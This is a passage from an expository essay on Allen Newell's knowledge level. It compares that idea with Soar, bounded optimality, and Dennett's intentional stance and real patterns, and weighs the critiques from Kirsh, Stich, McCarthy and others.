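Calling a theory an approximation can protect it from any evidence. If the man dials the right number, the observer can count this as a successful knowledge-level prediction, and if he dials the wrong one, the observer can blame his memory. Newell himself worried that declaring something an approximation "seems a general purpose dodge", which could be used to explain away every difficulty and so would not really resolve any.

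Newell replied that AI had a second approximation, the symbol level, to explain what the knowledge level missed. Researchers had spent twenty-five years building models of how a system searches through possibilities and its memory to choose an action. With such a model, explanations of the knowledge level's failures are no longer just excuses. "He forgot" explains nothing if the observer says it only after a man misdials a phone number, but it is testable if a theory of memory already implied that most people would forget a number of that length after a minute's conversation and remember a shorter one.

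This is a good defence of particular descriptions, provided that someone has the symbol-level theory and applies it before the behaviour occurs. It is a weaker defence of the general hypothesis that a knowledge level exists. Newell said that nothing guarantees how much of a system's behaviour the level covers, and he named no amount that would be too little. An observer could refute the claim that the commuter wants to save money by seeing her take taxis when the buses are running. It is much harder to say what would refute the claim that she has a knowledge level at all. The hypothesis would be doubtful if agents' goals and knowledge rarely predicted their behaviour better than their past habits did, but Newell did not propose such a test.

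In practice people rarely describe an agent purely at the knowledge level. Newell pointed out that they mix in a few facts about processing, in what he called "man-in-the-street psychology". They allow for forgetting, do not assume that someone who knows a fact has worked out its remote consequences, and expect less thinking from a person who is rushed or under stress. For example, if the commuter hears about the strike with two minutes to spare, an observer may predict that she will stick to her usual route, although with ten minutes she would have thought of sharing a taxi.

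Newell judged these mixed descriptions untidy and uneven, but often better than pure ones. Their weakness is that people have no good way to determine exactly which inferences someone else will make. People mostly imagine themselves in the other person's position and assume that the other person will forget or overlook the same things they would. This works between people because their memories fail in similar ways, and it should work less well for an agent that is built differently.

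Mixed descriptions also weaken the claim that the knowledge level is a level like the others. Programmers can usually ignore the circuits, but Newell admitted that mixtures of knowledge level and symbol level sometimes become the norm. If observers regularly need facts about memory and thinking time, the knowledge level is less independent of the symbol level than the symbol level is of the circuits.

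### Bounded tasks and open-ended ones

Kirsh's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Representation and Rationality* (1983), largely defends the knowledge level, but it also offers a way to tell in advance when to trust it. Kirsh wanted researchers to work out what a system must know to perform a task, then use the answer as a guide to the mechanisms inside. He thought this would succeed for vision and grammar, because researchers can state precisely what these faculties have to deliver and only a limited range of things can interfere with them. He doubted it would succeed for deliberation.

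His argument starts from the point that an agent can make a fully rational choice only if it knows which actions are open to it, what each would lead to, and how much it values the results. In chess, the rules specify the permitted moves and what each does to the board, and the player has one goal, checkmate. A guest at a buffet might have to choose between prawns, jellied eels, smoked salmon and salad. A theorist might list the consequences for the guest's health and enjoyment and consider the problem well defined. But if the guest then learns that the plates are porous, it also matters which food is runny, and it matters even more if guests must hold their plates in their laps.

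The theorist could add leaking plates to the list, but Kirsh argued that no list would be long enough. A situation has countless features, and which matter depends on the agent's ends. A guest who doesn't mind a mess can ignore the plates. So the theorist needs a complete list of the agent's ends before listing the consequences, and people do not have one. When a neighbour lights a cigarette after dinner, a guest may see a chance to smoke or to break the habit. Kirsh quoted the philosopher David Wiggins, who held that the concerns people bring to a situation compete, and that this is a mark of rationality "in the face of the plurality of human goods".

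This incompleteness is deeper than the princess's, because Kirsh's guest is still working out what the goals are, while she has two definite goals that conflict. Adding a preference between known goals would not help a theorist predict what the guest will do, because the guest may come to see the whole situation differently.

Kirsh accepted that people understand one another's choices. If someone says "He drew a knife. It was him or me", listeners grasp the reason at once. Kirsh suspected that this ability comes from shared biology and experience, and that nobody could write it down as a set of principles. If so, Newell's observer may predict a friend's actions well by imagining being in her place, even where no theory could predict them.

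Newell's examples fit this distinction, since finding one's bedroom is a bounded task and choosing between a lover's death and his marriage to a rival is open-ended. But it is hard to tell in advance which tasks are bounded. A commute becomes open-ended when the commuter passes an accident and has to decide whether to stop. Kirsh's conclusion was more cautious than his argument. He wrote that "all the facts have yet to come in", and that further work at the knowledge level might still find systems of inference adequate to human thought.

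### Intelligence as closeness to the ideal

Newell said that systems are rational to the extent that they approximate a knowledge-level description. Rosenbloom and colleagues used a similar definition of intelligence, which they called straightforward, "though not uncontroversial", to assess Soar, their program for general intelligence. Until then, researchers had described general intelligence by listing abilities that it seemed to need, such as learning or working on many kinds of task. With only a list, they could not tell whether a new form of learning was essential or merely "an interesting oddity", or whether they had left out something vital. An ideal of intelligence would let them derive the list.

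Soar keeps its long-term knowledge in rules called productions, which add information to a working memory when certain conditions hold. It makes a decision as follows:

1. All the productions whose conditions match the current situation act at once, and this repeats until no more match. Some of them add preferences, such as "this move is better than that one".
2. If the preferences single out one option, Soar takes it.
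3. If they do not, Soar has reached an impasse. It sets itself the subgoal of resolving the impasse, and may do so by trying out the options internally and evaluating the results.
4. When it succeeds, it stores a new production that summarises how it reached the answer. This is called chunking, and it lets Soar skip the search when a similar case comes up.

In the Eight Puzzle, for example, a player slides numbered tiles around a small frame to put them in order. If Soar has no reason to prefer one slide to another, it can look ahead to see where each would lead and then store a preference. Soar can use some of its knowledge quickly through its productions. Search is slower, but with enough time and memory it can in principle draw on everything Soar knows at the knowledge level. Chunking stores the results of search as new productions, which brings Soar closer to an agent that can use all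 of its knowledge at once.

An impasse in Soar is often much easier to resolve than the princess's dilemma, though the two look alike. Two slides tie because Soar has not yet worked out something that follows from the knowledge it already has, and more computing can break the tie. The princess could keep thinking without learning anything that would make her goals compatible.

Rosenbloom and colleagues examined how Soar handled three kinds of knowledge. It handled procedural knowledge (about its own actions) adequately, but they still had significant questions about episodic knowledge (of what has happened to it) and declarative knowledge (of what is true in the world). Most of the trouble arose because Soar learned only by chunking. In one task, it had to learn pairs of nonsense words so that it would answer "bej" when given "gaf". The obvious method created a production that tested for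 the first letter of "bej" before retrieving "bej", so it was useless when Soar had been given only "gaf". The researchers worked around this by having Soar first retrieve a partial description of the answer and then use that to find the word.

They also admitted that they had not yet shown how Soar's way of making decisions lets it approximate the principle of rationality within limits of time and memory. They called this the most important part still missing. Without it, they could say which kinds of knowledge Soar could store and use, but not how close its choices came to an ideal agent's.

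Newell also proposed Soar as a theory of human thinking. His reply about approximation relied on such a theory, because he needed a symbol-level account of where people depart from the knowledge level. The review *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* considered Soar perhaps the most developed theory of its kind, but found it "ill specified" as a psychological theory and concluded that it did not stand up to close empirical scrutiny. For human behaviour, then, the theory meant to keep "approximation" from being an excuse was itself in doubt. The reply is more secure for a computer program, because anyone can read the code to find out why the program failed to use something it knew.

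Another difficulty is that the ideal describes competence, not performance. In linguistics, as Kirsh explained, competence commonly means what a speaker could do with unlimited memory, time and computing power, and performance is what the speaker actually does. Two chess programs may have the same knowledge in Newell's sense even if one finds the best move in a minute and the other would need a century. The definition makes the faster program more intelligent, but gives no way to weigh its speed against, say, a slightly better move.

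### Building the cost of thinking into the standard

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argued that AI had been pursuing the wrong ideal, which they traced to a definition of rationality that John McCarthy proposed in 1958 and Newell's principle restated. In their view, this led researchers to build programs that would eventually make the right choice, and then try to speed them up. They called this ability to make the right choice eventually "calculative rationality". A chess program can have it and still be worthless, because it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move.

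An obvious repair is to have the agent choose how much to think before each decision. But working out the best amount of thinking also takes time, and can be harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian therefore moved the question from the agent to its designer, who chooses a program once, for all the decisions it will face. They defined the old ideal and the new one as follows:

perfect rationality: f* = argmax V(f, E), over all agent functions f

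bounded optimality: l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that run on machine M

Here "argmax" means "whichever gives the highest value". E is the range of environments the agent may meet, and V is the average value of what happens there, according to a utility function the designer supplies. An agent function is an abstract rule that gives an action for every possible series of observations, whether or not any machine could compute it in time. The new definition considers only programs that a given machine can run, and it scores what they actually do, including any delays. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) describes this as a change from optimising actions to optimising programs.

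In tournament chess, no program on an ordinary computer can always play the move that maximises its expected points, because it would run out of time before finding it. But only a finite number of programs fit in the computer's memory, and at least one of them must have the highest expected score.

One of their examples shows how the standard changes the answer. An agent has three procedures for choosing an action. A takes two seconds and earns 0.2 on average, B takes five seconds and earns 0.5, and C takes seven seconds and earns 0.7. If the agent knows that it has eight seconds, it should simply run C. Now suppose that the deadline may fall at any moment within ten seconds, with equal probability, and that the agent must then act on the best answer it has. If it runs A and then B, it has A's answer from the second to the seventh second, and B's answer after that:

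A then B: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

C alone: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

The procedure that gives the best answers is now the worse choice. Russell and Subramanian applied the same method to a machine that reads addresses on letters and must send each letter to a bin before the next arrives. They proved that their designs were the best possible for simple agents of this kind, but expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for more complex ones. For those they proposed a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as any rival on the original machine.

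Bounded optimality deals with the slow thinker better than Newell's approximation does, because it assigns a value to speed. But to predict a bounded-optimal agent, an observer can't simply imagine having its goals, and must also know what machine it runs on and how long its procedures take, which the knowledge level leaves out. It also doesn't help with the princess, who had no way of ranking the two outcomes, because it relies on the designer to supply the ranking.

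*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes a less demanding standard for judging AI agents. It draws on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, in which real agents look for solutions that are good enough given their limits. The paper suggests that an agent behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable given the information, time and resources it had. It also makes the agent responsible for deciding how much money, computing and human attention to use on a decision. An observer can often find out an agent's deadline and budget without examining its program, so this standard stays closer to Newell's idea of describing an agent from the outside. But it is less exact than requiring the action with the highest score, because more than one action can be reasonable.

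## How the knowledge level compares with Dennett's intentional stance

By the time of Newell's address, the philosopher Daniel Dennett had spent about ten years developing a similar way of describing agents. His central idea was the intentional system, which is anything whose behaviour people can usefully predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Philosophers use "intentional" for states that are about something, so the belief that it is raining is intentional even though nobody forms it on purpose.

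Dennett usually explained the idea with a chess-playing computer. The philosopher Stephen Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981, reprinted 2011), quotes his account from *Brainstorms* (1978), a collection of Dennett's essays. Someone who wants to predict the computer's next move can adopt any of three stances towards it:

- Physical stance: work from the actual state of the machine and the laws of nature, tracing the energy of each input through the circuits until the printer types a move. This would succeed in principle, but there are far too many variables for anyone to do it.
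- Design stance: work from knowledge of how the program was designed, often without looking inside the machine. The prediction will be right as long as nothing breaks down.
- Intentional stance: work out what a good or reasonable reply would be, given the information the computer has, and expect that reply.

The design stance assumes that the machine works as designed. The intentional stance takes the least work, but it also assumes that the design is rational. Suppose a chess program looks only two moves ahead, and moving its queen to a tempting square would lose the queen on the third move. An opponent who takes the intentional stance will expect the program to avoid that square, but one who has read its code will expect it to move there.

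Dennett thought the intentional stance was usually the most appropriate for systems too complex to predict from the physical or design stance. People can settle in practice whether it works for a given object without deciding whether the object "really" has beliefs.

### What a system ought to believe and want

Dennett later turned the stance into a recipe, which Young and West quote from his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987):

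1. Decide to treat the object as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

An earlier version, which Stich quotes, gives some guidance on the second and third steps. A system ought to have the beliefs that suit its senses, needs and history, so most of its beliefs will be true and relevant to its life. It ought to have the desires that suit its biological needs and the most practicable ways of meeting them. Evolved creatures therefore want to survive and reproduce, and so want food, security, health, sex, wealth and power.

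An observer could apply Dennett's recipe to a commuter he has never met. She walks past a notice about the bus strike every evening, so she ought to know about it. She needs an income, so she ought to want to keep her job and arrive on time. He predicts that she will take a taxi. Newell's observer would predict her action in much the same way, but Newell gave no rule for what an agent ought to want, so the observer would first have to find out her goals. Dennett's recipe is more useful for predicting a stranger, but it can mislead. If the commuter is rich and goes to the office only for company, the observer has assumed the wrong goal.

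The word "ought" also helps an observer choose between descriptions. A frog that snaps at flies will also snap at a small lead pellet. This is a mistake if the frog wants to satisfy its hunger, but not if it wants to eat small dark objects. In his notes on Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1988), McCarthy says that either description is possible, but that the one in terms of dark objects explains less about the frog. Dennett's rule about biological needs also favours the description in terms of hunger. Without a rule of this kind, an observer could always choose a goal so narrow that it only restates what the animal did.

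Dennett considered these rules an unfinished theory. He expected a general account of what it is rational to believe, want and do, which he called intentional-system theory. It would be closely related to decision theory, game theory and epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief. Stich points out that none of these disciplines covers what a particular creature ought to believe or want, and Dennett accepted that intentional-system theory was at an early stage.

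Newell also looked to decision theory and concluded that no principle determines every choice. This is compatible with Dennett's position, because even under a complete theory of rationality, the princess in Newell's example might have no better reason to choose one door than the other. Her choice would then be unpredictable from the intentional stance as well.

### Newell's own comparison

Newell discussed Dennett in a short part of his address on the relationship between AI and philosophy. He began with Franz Brentano, who in 1874 used intentionality to distinguish the mental from the physical. In Newell's summary, Brentano's analysis meant that anyone who viewed a system as physical could not also ascribe intentionality to it. AI researchers could hardly accept this, because they were trying to build physical systems with mental functions. Newell thought Dennett had taken an important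 step by keeping the idea of an intentional system and dropping this restriction. Young and West quote Newell as saying that the intentional stance is "unalterably separated from the physical", but in the address those words describe the older doctrine that Dennett rejected.

Newell matched Dennett's intentional stance with the knowledge level, and what Dennett called the subpersonal stance with the symbol level. The subpersonal stance describes the processes inside a person or machine, and Dennett often illustrated it with flow diagrams of AI programs. Newell had "little doubt" that he and Dennett were trying to characterise exactly the same class of systems, and he thought rationality was central to both theories in the same way.

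Among the differences Newell also listed was that Dennett did not mention knowledge. This is partly a matter of vocabulary, since AI researchers say "knowledge" where philosophers would say "belief", but the word also reflects how AI researchers work. Designers of a speech-recognition program might say that a table "holds the knowledge" of how neighbouring sounds alter one another, before anyone has written the procedures that will use it. Newell took them to mean that such procedures must exist and could lead the program to act on that knowledge. He wanted a theory that made sense of such remarks about parts of a program, whereas Dennett's chess example starts with a whole machine and its moves.

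Unlike Newell, Dennett had given no technical analysis of intentions, at least in the papers Newell had seen. Readers could tell roughly which systems Dennett meant, but he had not defined them exactly. This was a fair complaint about his 1978 work. In 1981, Dennett published rules about what a system ought to believe and want. These partly answered the complaint, but they were still much looser than Newell's account of how an agent selects actions.

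Newell also said that Dennett did not deal with the details of reduction, meaning how the intentional description relates to a program. Dennett had a reason for saying little about this. Stich retells Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, built to match a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes model Mary's as closely as anyone could wish. Sally produces the same outputs from the same inputs as Ruth but computes them differently, and her delays and errors may not match Mary's. Dennett held that Mary's beliefs and desires are just as useful for predicting Sally's actions as for predicting Ruth's. An observer who takes the intentional stance therefore assumes nothing about the program inside except that it produces this kind of behaviour.

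Newell could accept almost all of this. On his theory, Ruth and Sally have the same knowledge but represent it differently. But he also required each robot to contain a symbol system that carries the knowledge, and Dennett did not. Basden observes that neural networks, which compute with large numbers of simple connected units, seem to have no symbol level but can still give results that make sense at the knowledge level. If he is right, such a network is a counterexample to Newell's hypothesis but not a problem for Dennett, whose observer only has to predict what the network will do.

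Newell wanted to define a term that AI researchers already used, whereas Dennett wanted to make ordinary talk of beliefs and desires scientifically respectable. According to Stich, Dennett modeled this project on Church's thesis, the proposal to identify the informal notion of a step-by-step mathematical procedure with the precise notion of what a Turing machine can compute. Nobody can prove such a proposal, but mathematicians generally accept this one because the precise notion covers the same cases and is more powerful.

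Dennett argued that if people cannot truly be said to have beliefs and desires, they cannot be said to act responsibly or to know right from wrong. Suppose that believing that snow is white meant running a particular kind of program. If psychologists then found that no single program is common to everyone who seems to believe it, the theory would imply that there is no such belief. Dennett's account avoids this danger because it does not identify beliefs with states of a program. Newell's account partly avoids it too, since different programs can carry the same knowledge.

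The last difference on Newell's list was that Dennett treated a level as something the observer adopts, whereas Newell held that levels exist in the world. This is their deepest disagreement, but the chess player would predict the same move on either view.

Newell also acknowledged that his theory of the knowledge level assumes knowledge is about something, such as a bus or a bishop, without explaining how a physical state can be about anything. He expected the explanation to come partly from the symbol level, where symbols stand for things outside the system, and partly from the mechanisms below it.

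### The exchange from 1986 to 1993

Newell said in his address that the two theories deserved a detailed comparison, and he and Dennett returned to the subject several times. Newell's chapter "The Symbol Level and the Knowledge Level" appeared in a 1986 book on the computational theory of mind, along with Dennett's commentary, "Is there an Autonomous 'Knowledge Level'?" Newell called a level autonomous if it could be defined on its own terms.

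In 1988 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a set of commentaries on Dennett's book. Newell contributed *The intentional stance and the knowledge level*, and Dennett replied to the commentators in *Science, Philosophy, and Interpretation*. Newell returned to his own theory in *Reflections on the knowledge level* (1993), published the year after he died.

Newell had not moved towards Dennett's view of levels. In passages that Basden quotes and summarises, he repeated that the knowledge level is a fact of nature and complained that nobody had taken seriously, "or even been intrigued with", the proposition that it was not invented.

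This conviction affected how Newell classified his later problem-space computational model, which describes a system by its possible states, its desired states, and its knowledge of which step to take next. The model is more abstract than a program but more detailed than a list of goals and knowledge, so it seems to belong between the symbol level and the knowledge level. Basden reports that Newell assigned it to the symbol level because he knew of no way to have "a genuine system level" between the two. If levels were only convenient stances, he could have added one there.

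Basden also quotes the AI researcher Daniel Bobrow, who said that Newell's main surprise and regret was that nobody had worked out the knowledge level in technical detail. Newell had made much the same complaint about Dennett's theory in 1980. AI researchers had welcomed the knowledge level and often cited it, but few had examined it closely.

### People who reason badly

Newell gave "If you know that 2 + 2 = 4, why did you write 5?" as an example of everyday knowledge-level talk. The speaker is puzzled because the person's action does not follow from their knowledge. Mistakes like this are common, and Stich's main objection to Dennett is based on them.

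Stich thought much of what Dennett said was close to the truth, but wanted to rid the theory of its "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality". People often reason badly, and in everyday life others have no trouble describing them when they do. A theory that credits people only with the beliefs they ought to have will misdescribe those who reason badly.

For example, a customer buys a book for $6.40 with a ten-dollar bill, and the bookseller hands back $4.60. The bookseller can see the price and the bill and knows how to subtract, so he ought to believe that the change is $3.60. An observer who credits him with that belief, and with a wish not to lose money, will wrongly predict that he hands back $3.60. If the observer instead says that the bookseller thought the change was $4.60, he describes the mistake correctly but abandons the rule that a system has the beliefs it ought to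 have. Stich preferred a "derationalized" version of the intentional system that dropped the demand for ideal rationality.

Judging by Stich's account, Dennett answered that he did not mean to describe everyday psychology exactly as people use it. He considered it messy and in danger of incoherence. He allowed that someone could study it as an anthropologist would, recording everything people include in it, however misguided. But he wanted to prepare it for use in science by keeping "the parts of folk psychology worth caring about". So if ordinary people credit the bookseller with a belief that the new theory does not recognise, it may be an improvement on everyday psychology.

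This defends Dennett against the charge that he has misdescribed ordinary concepts, but it does not help the observer, who still expects $3.60. To predict the mistake, Dennett can fall back on the design stance. He had already said that Sally and Mary might share all their beliefs yet make different errors, which implies that errors depend on the program. An account of how people subtract might show that the bookseller forgot to carry a one. Newell would say much the same, since he also left such lapses to the symbol level. But an observer seldom has such an account of another person's mind in time for it to be useful.

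People sometimes predict one another's mistakes, and they may use a different rule when they do. McCarthy's notes record two principles from Dennett's book for ascribing beliefs and desires. The normative principle ascribes those a creature ought to have in its circumstances, while the projective principle ascribes those the observer would have in its place. An observer who tends to make mistakes when carrying a one may expect the bookseller to make them too.

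Newell's observer, who imagines having the agent's goals and works out what to do, is closer to the projective principle. Newell did not list this difference between the theories. But projection has its own problem. McCarthy quoted the philosopher W. V. Quine's observation that people who cast themselves in someone else's role "do not generally know how much reality to hold constant". A mathematician imagining herself as the bookseller has to decide whether to imagine being worse at arithmetic, and by how much.

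McCarthy suggested a more cautious way to use the intentional stance, based on a comparison with a JK flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. The manufacturer specifies how the circuit will behave only if the power supply is steady, the two inputs change only while a timing signal is off, and exactly one of them is on when that signal comes on. If an engineer breaks these rules, the manufacturer guarantees nothing, not even that two units will behave alike. In McCarthy's view, an intentional system is similarly predictable only if it starts in a proper state and receives proper inputs.

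On this view, an observer would assume that the bookseller is rational only under certain conditions. The observer would predict correct change when the bookseller is rested, sober and dealing with easy sums, and make no prediction for the end of a long day. If the observer stated these conditions beforehand, wrong change given under them would count against the prediction. However, nobody has a specification sheet for people, and McCarthy did not say how to write one.

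### McCarthy, Marr, Pylyshyn and Popper

McCarthy had his own theory of when to describe machines in mental terms, which he presented in "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines" (1979). Newell said the essay made many of the same points as his address but did not propose a new computer system level.

A thermostat illustrates how Dennett, Newell and Basden differ. Someone might say that it thinks the room is cold and wants it to be warmer. On Dennett's definition, the thermostat is a doubtful case, because anyone who knows what thermostats are designed to do can predict it just as efficiently without mentioning beliefs. On Newell's, it has no knowledge level, because only symbol systems have one and a strip of metal that bends with the heat is not a symbol system. Basden thinks even the computer in a car engine probably has no knowledge level.

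McCarthy was more interested in what a designer would have to put inside the thermostat. If the thermostat has its own wire to the furnace, it can send a bare signal, because the wire determines what the signal is for. If it shares a line with several thermometers and a furnace that can also refill its own water tank, its message must specify whether the furnace should heat or refill the tank. The messages need still more grammar and meaning if the designers want to add new kinds of furnace later. McCarthy pointed out that the thermostat's messages can become more complex in this way "without even complicating its decisions", so an observer who only predicts when the heat will come on would not notice the change.

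This was why McCarthy thought Dennett made too little use of the design stance. He also rejected the idea that prediction is the only goal of science. An astronomer could predict the paths of the planets perfectly, for any length of time, and still not know that energy and momentum are conserved. Similarly, people want to know more about a man's beliefs than what he will do next. They may want to know, for instance, that nothing anyone says will convince him that 2 + 2 = 5. This claim covers every possible conversation, so no list of successful predictions would establish it. Newell's theory is less open to this criticism, because he paired the knowledge level with an account of the programs beneath it.

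David Marr, who studied vision, also put an abstract description at the top of a set of levels. His computational level gives the function a system computes, his algorithmic level the procedure it uses, and his implementational level the hardware that carries out the procedure. The computational level resembles Newell's knowledge level because it leaves out the program, but it need not mention goals or knowledge. For example, the square-root key on a pocket calculator can be described at Marr's top level without attributing goals to the calculator. McCarthy remarked that there are levels more abstract than Marr's highest, such as one that gives the reasons for choosing a function. An account of an agent's goals could supply such reasons.

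Young and West argue that Marr's levels are ways of asking questions about a system, so researchers can apply them within each of Newell's levels. An engineer could ask what function an adding circuit computes, what procedure it follows and what it is made of, without leaving the lower levels of Newell's scheme. Young and West therefore see no conflict between the two sets of levels.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who commented on a draft of Newell's address, distinguished levels by the vocabulary needed to describe them. In *Computation and cognition* (1980, online 2010), he proposed that there is a natural domain of human functioning with its own vocabulary. He based this on the view that computers and people are both physical systems in which rules acting on symbolic representations govern behaviour. Pylyshyn therefore agreed with Newell that an account of thinking has to include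 internal symbols, which Dennett's observer can ignore.

The philosopher Karl Popper came closest to Newell's law of behaviour. His rationality principle, which he applied to the social sciences, also predicts what people will do from their goals and their beliefs about their situation. Young and West say it appears identical to Newell's principle and think Newell was probably referring to it, although he did not cite Popper. The address gives little support for the idea that Newell was referring to Popper, since he credited Simon and the practice of AI researchers and said in a footnote that he was not trying to respond to the philosophical literature on rationality.

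Popper and Newell drew opposite conclusions from the principle. According to Young and West, Popper accepted that it let social scientists predict accurately, but he regarded it only as a way of gaining knowledge and classed cognitive science as a pseudo-science on that basis. His critics found it odd that something unscientific could predict so well. Newell took the same kind of predictive success as a reason to believe that agents really have a knowledge level.

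## Whether an agent's goals and knowledge are real features of it

Predictive success was not Newell's only reason for thinking that agents really have a knowledge level. Newell also argued from the nature of computer system levels in general:

1. Only some systems have a description at a given level, so a level picks out a real class of systems.
2. The knowledge level is a level of this kind.
3. The knowledge level is therefore real, and not just a point of view.

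Newell supported the first premise by contrasting levels with mass, which every object has, and by saying that nobody can create a level just by thinking it up. Engineers must also be able to build systems to order at that level by routine methods, and "Nature has a say" in whether they can.

But a description can fit only some things and still depend on the people who use it. Only some plants are weeds, for example, and which ones depends on what gardeners want to grow. Newell could answer that an observer can predict an agent's actions from its goals and knowledge, whereas nobody can predict how a plant will grow from the fact that it is a weed. This is fair, but it makes the argument rely on predictive success after all, and the fact that only some systems have a knowledge level then matters little.

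The second premise is harder to defend, because the knowledge level lacks all four features that the lower levels share. Two of the differences seem harmless, because physicists also use single laws that cover a whole system, and a gas really has a temperature even though temperature has no parts. The other two are more troubling. Engineers can locate the medium of a lower level inside the machine, but nobody can locate knowledge there. And an agent's goals and knowledge often do not fully determine its behaviour.

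Newell himself called the configuration level, which describes only the flow of data, "more nearly a pure level of abstraction than a true system level" because it lacks a full set of laws of behaviour. The knowledge level also lacks a full set. Its one law yields many predictions, but by this standard it is at best a borderline case of a true system level.

The knowledge level also did badly on the test of routine construction. Writing a program in an ordinary programming language automatically produces a system that can manipulate symbols, but Newell said that no comparable method guaranteed a goal-directed system. He thought his theory might lead to such a method, but admitted that this was "still mostly hope".

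The knowledge level differs from the lower levels in another way, which Newell did not include among his four differences. The lower levels describe only the inside of a machine. Newell pointed out that an aeroplane's computer has a register-transfer description but the aeroplane does not. Yet he defined knowledge entirely in terms of the agent's environment. This suggests that an agent's knowledge is a feature of the agent together with its surroundings, rather than of the agent alone. Such a feature can still be real, just as a house can really be north of a river although nobody could discover this by examining only the house.

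Basden concludes that Newell never justified his claim that levels exist. Basden thinks a justification would have to explain what all levels have in common and how to judge proposed new ones.

### Newell as a pragmatist

Young and West offer a justification on Newell's behalf by reading him as a pragmatist in the tradition of the American philosophers Charles Sanders Peirce and William James. Peirce held that our whole idea of a thing is our idea of its practical effects. On this view, knowledge is real because of what people achieve with it, such as buildings and medical cures. Young and West compare knowledge to gravity, which is invisible but acts on physical objects.

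According to Young and West, Newell treated the knowledge level as real because distinguishing it gives a simple and satisfactory view of knowledge and clears up some confusions in AI. This is a reasonable way to defend the level, but there is less evidence that Newell held this view than they suggest. He did claim those benefits, but one paragraph earlier he gave a different reason for the reality of levels, which was that they are "genuine specializations". Young and West's account therefore makes him sound more like a pragmatist than he was.

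Young and West wrongly attribute to Newell the doctrine that the intentional is cut off from the physical, and they misapply some of his other remarks. To explain the sense in which he thought levels were real, they quote his remark that a level's medium stays passive until components act on it. In the address, Newell was describing the lower levels, and he went on to say that knowledge is different. Young and West also say that computer system levels describe the relation between an agent and its environment. That is a fair account of the knowledge level, but in the passage they cite, Newell said that levels describe "the internal structure of a particular class of systems".

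Newell's method did have something pragmatic about it. He said that the way to correct his theory was to pay more attention to what proved "pragmatically successful" in AI. He also said that if AI's practice were fundamentally flawed, people would have to discover the nature of intelligence some other way. That fits ordinary realism at least as well as pragmatism.

### Dennett's real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended a mild, intermediate sort of realism about beliefs. He compared them to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is an abstract point, but engineers can use it to predict whether a lorry will tip over. Dennett contrasted it with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless.

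On this view, beliefs are worth taking seriously because they capture patterns in behaviour. A pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. Dennett illustrated this with six pictures, labelled A to F, each made of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A program produced all six by printing ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on across every row, which gives five black blocks like a crude bar code. The program also added noise by switching the colour of some dots at random.

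To send someone one of these pictures, a person could list all 900 dots, using one bit for each. Alternatively, the person could send the instruction and a list of the dots that break it. If a proportion p of the dots break it, information theory gives the average length of the most efficient list:

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits

For the noise levels in the six pictures, the results are:

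| Picture | Dots switched | Bits needed to list the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 |
| B | 10% | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 730 |
| E | 33% | 823 |
| F | 50% | 900 |

The instruction takes perhaps a few dozen bits more. The saving is large for D and small for E. There is no saving for F, because it is no different from a picture made by tossing a coin for every dot. The program followed the same instruction to make F, but the noise destroyed every trace of it. By Dennett's test, the first five pictures contain a real pattern and F does not.

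The same test can be used on an agent. An observer could record every journey the commuter makes in a year, or he could note that she wants to reach the office by nine as cheaply as possible and list only the mornings when she did something else. If the second record is shorter, her goal is real in the same sense as the blocks. If listing the exceptions takes as much space as listing the journeys, the description is worthless and the observer can give it up. Newell's hypothesis included no such test for when to give up.

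Patterns can also make prediction easier. Dennett discussed the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. One arrangement of five cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps, although no cell moves. Someone who recognises a glider in an empty part of the grid can predict where it will be without working out the state of each cell.

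The philosopher Jerry Fodor had a stricter requirement. As Dennett described it, the patterns people see in one another's behaviour reveal something real only if a hidden process contains the pattern in pure form, which errors and accidents then partly obscure. The six pictures were made this way, but Dennett did not think beliefs had to be. In his view, the commuter's behaviour can show that she wants to be punctual even if her brain contains no sentence about punctuality. Newell's position was between theirs, since he required symbols inside the agent but did not expect to find a separate symbol for each thing it knows.

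A more serious difficulty is that people can divide the same data into pattern and noise in many ways. One observer might say the commuter wants to save money, and list thirty exceptions. Another might say she wants to read on the bus, and list thirty different exceptions. Both records may be shorter than a full list of her journeys, in which case both goals pass the test. But they lead to different predictions about what she will do if the bus fare doubles.

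Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short computer program should be able to interpret the system that way. This would rule out beliefs that someone could read into a rock only with an elaborate code. It might not decide between the two accounts of the commuter, since both are easy to apply.

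### Lecterns and physicists

In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) replied to the philosopher Mark Richard, who had argued that Dennett could not explain why a lectern has no beliefs. Richard pointed out that an observer could predict the lectern's behaviour perfectly by saying that it wants to stay where it is. Dennett answered that treating a lectern as an agent gives no advantage over treating it as a physical object, and that a single successful prediction counts for very little. In his view, people have beliefs because others can easily make any number of predictions about them in new situations, and most of these turn out right.

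Dennett granted that some unimaginably long list of physical conditions would match every prediction anyone could make from a person's beliefs and desires, though Richard had taken him to deny this. Such a list wouldn't show that beliefs and desires are unreal, because a similar list could replace the word "herbivore", and herbivores are real.

Dennett argued that even someone who could perfectly predict a person's movements from physics would notice simple regularities in the results and be unable to explain them without treating the person as an agent. Suppose a physicist can calculate the path of every particle in the commuter's city. One morning the commuter hears about a bus strike on the radio, another day she reads a notice, and another day a neighbour shouts the news across the street. Each time, the physicist correctly predicts that her body will end up in a taxi. Sound waves and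 ink have little in common physically, but she learns from each that there are no buses.

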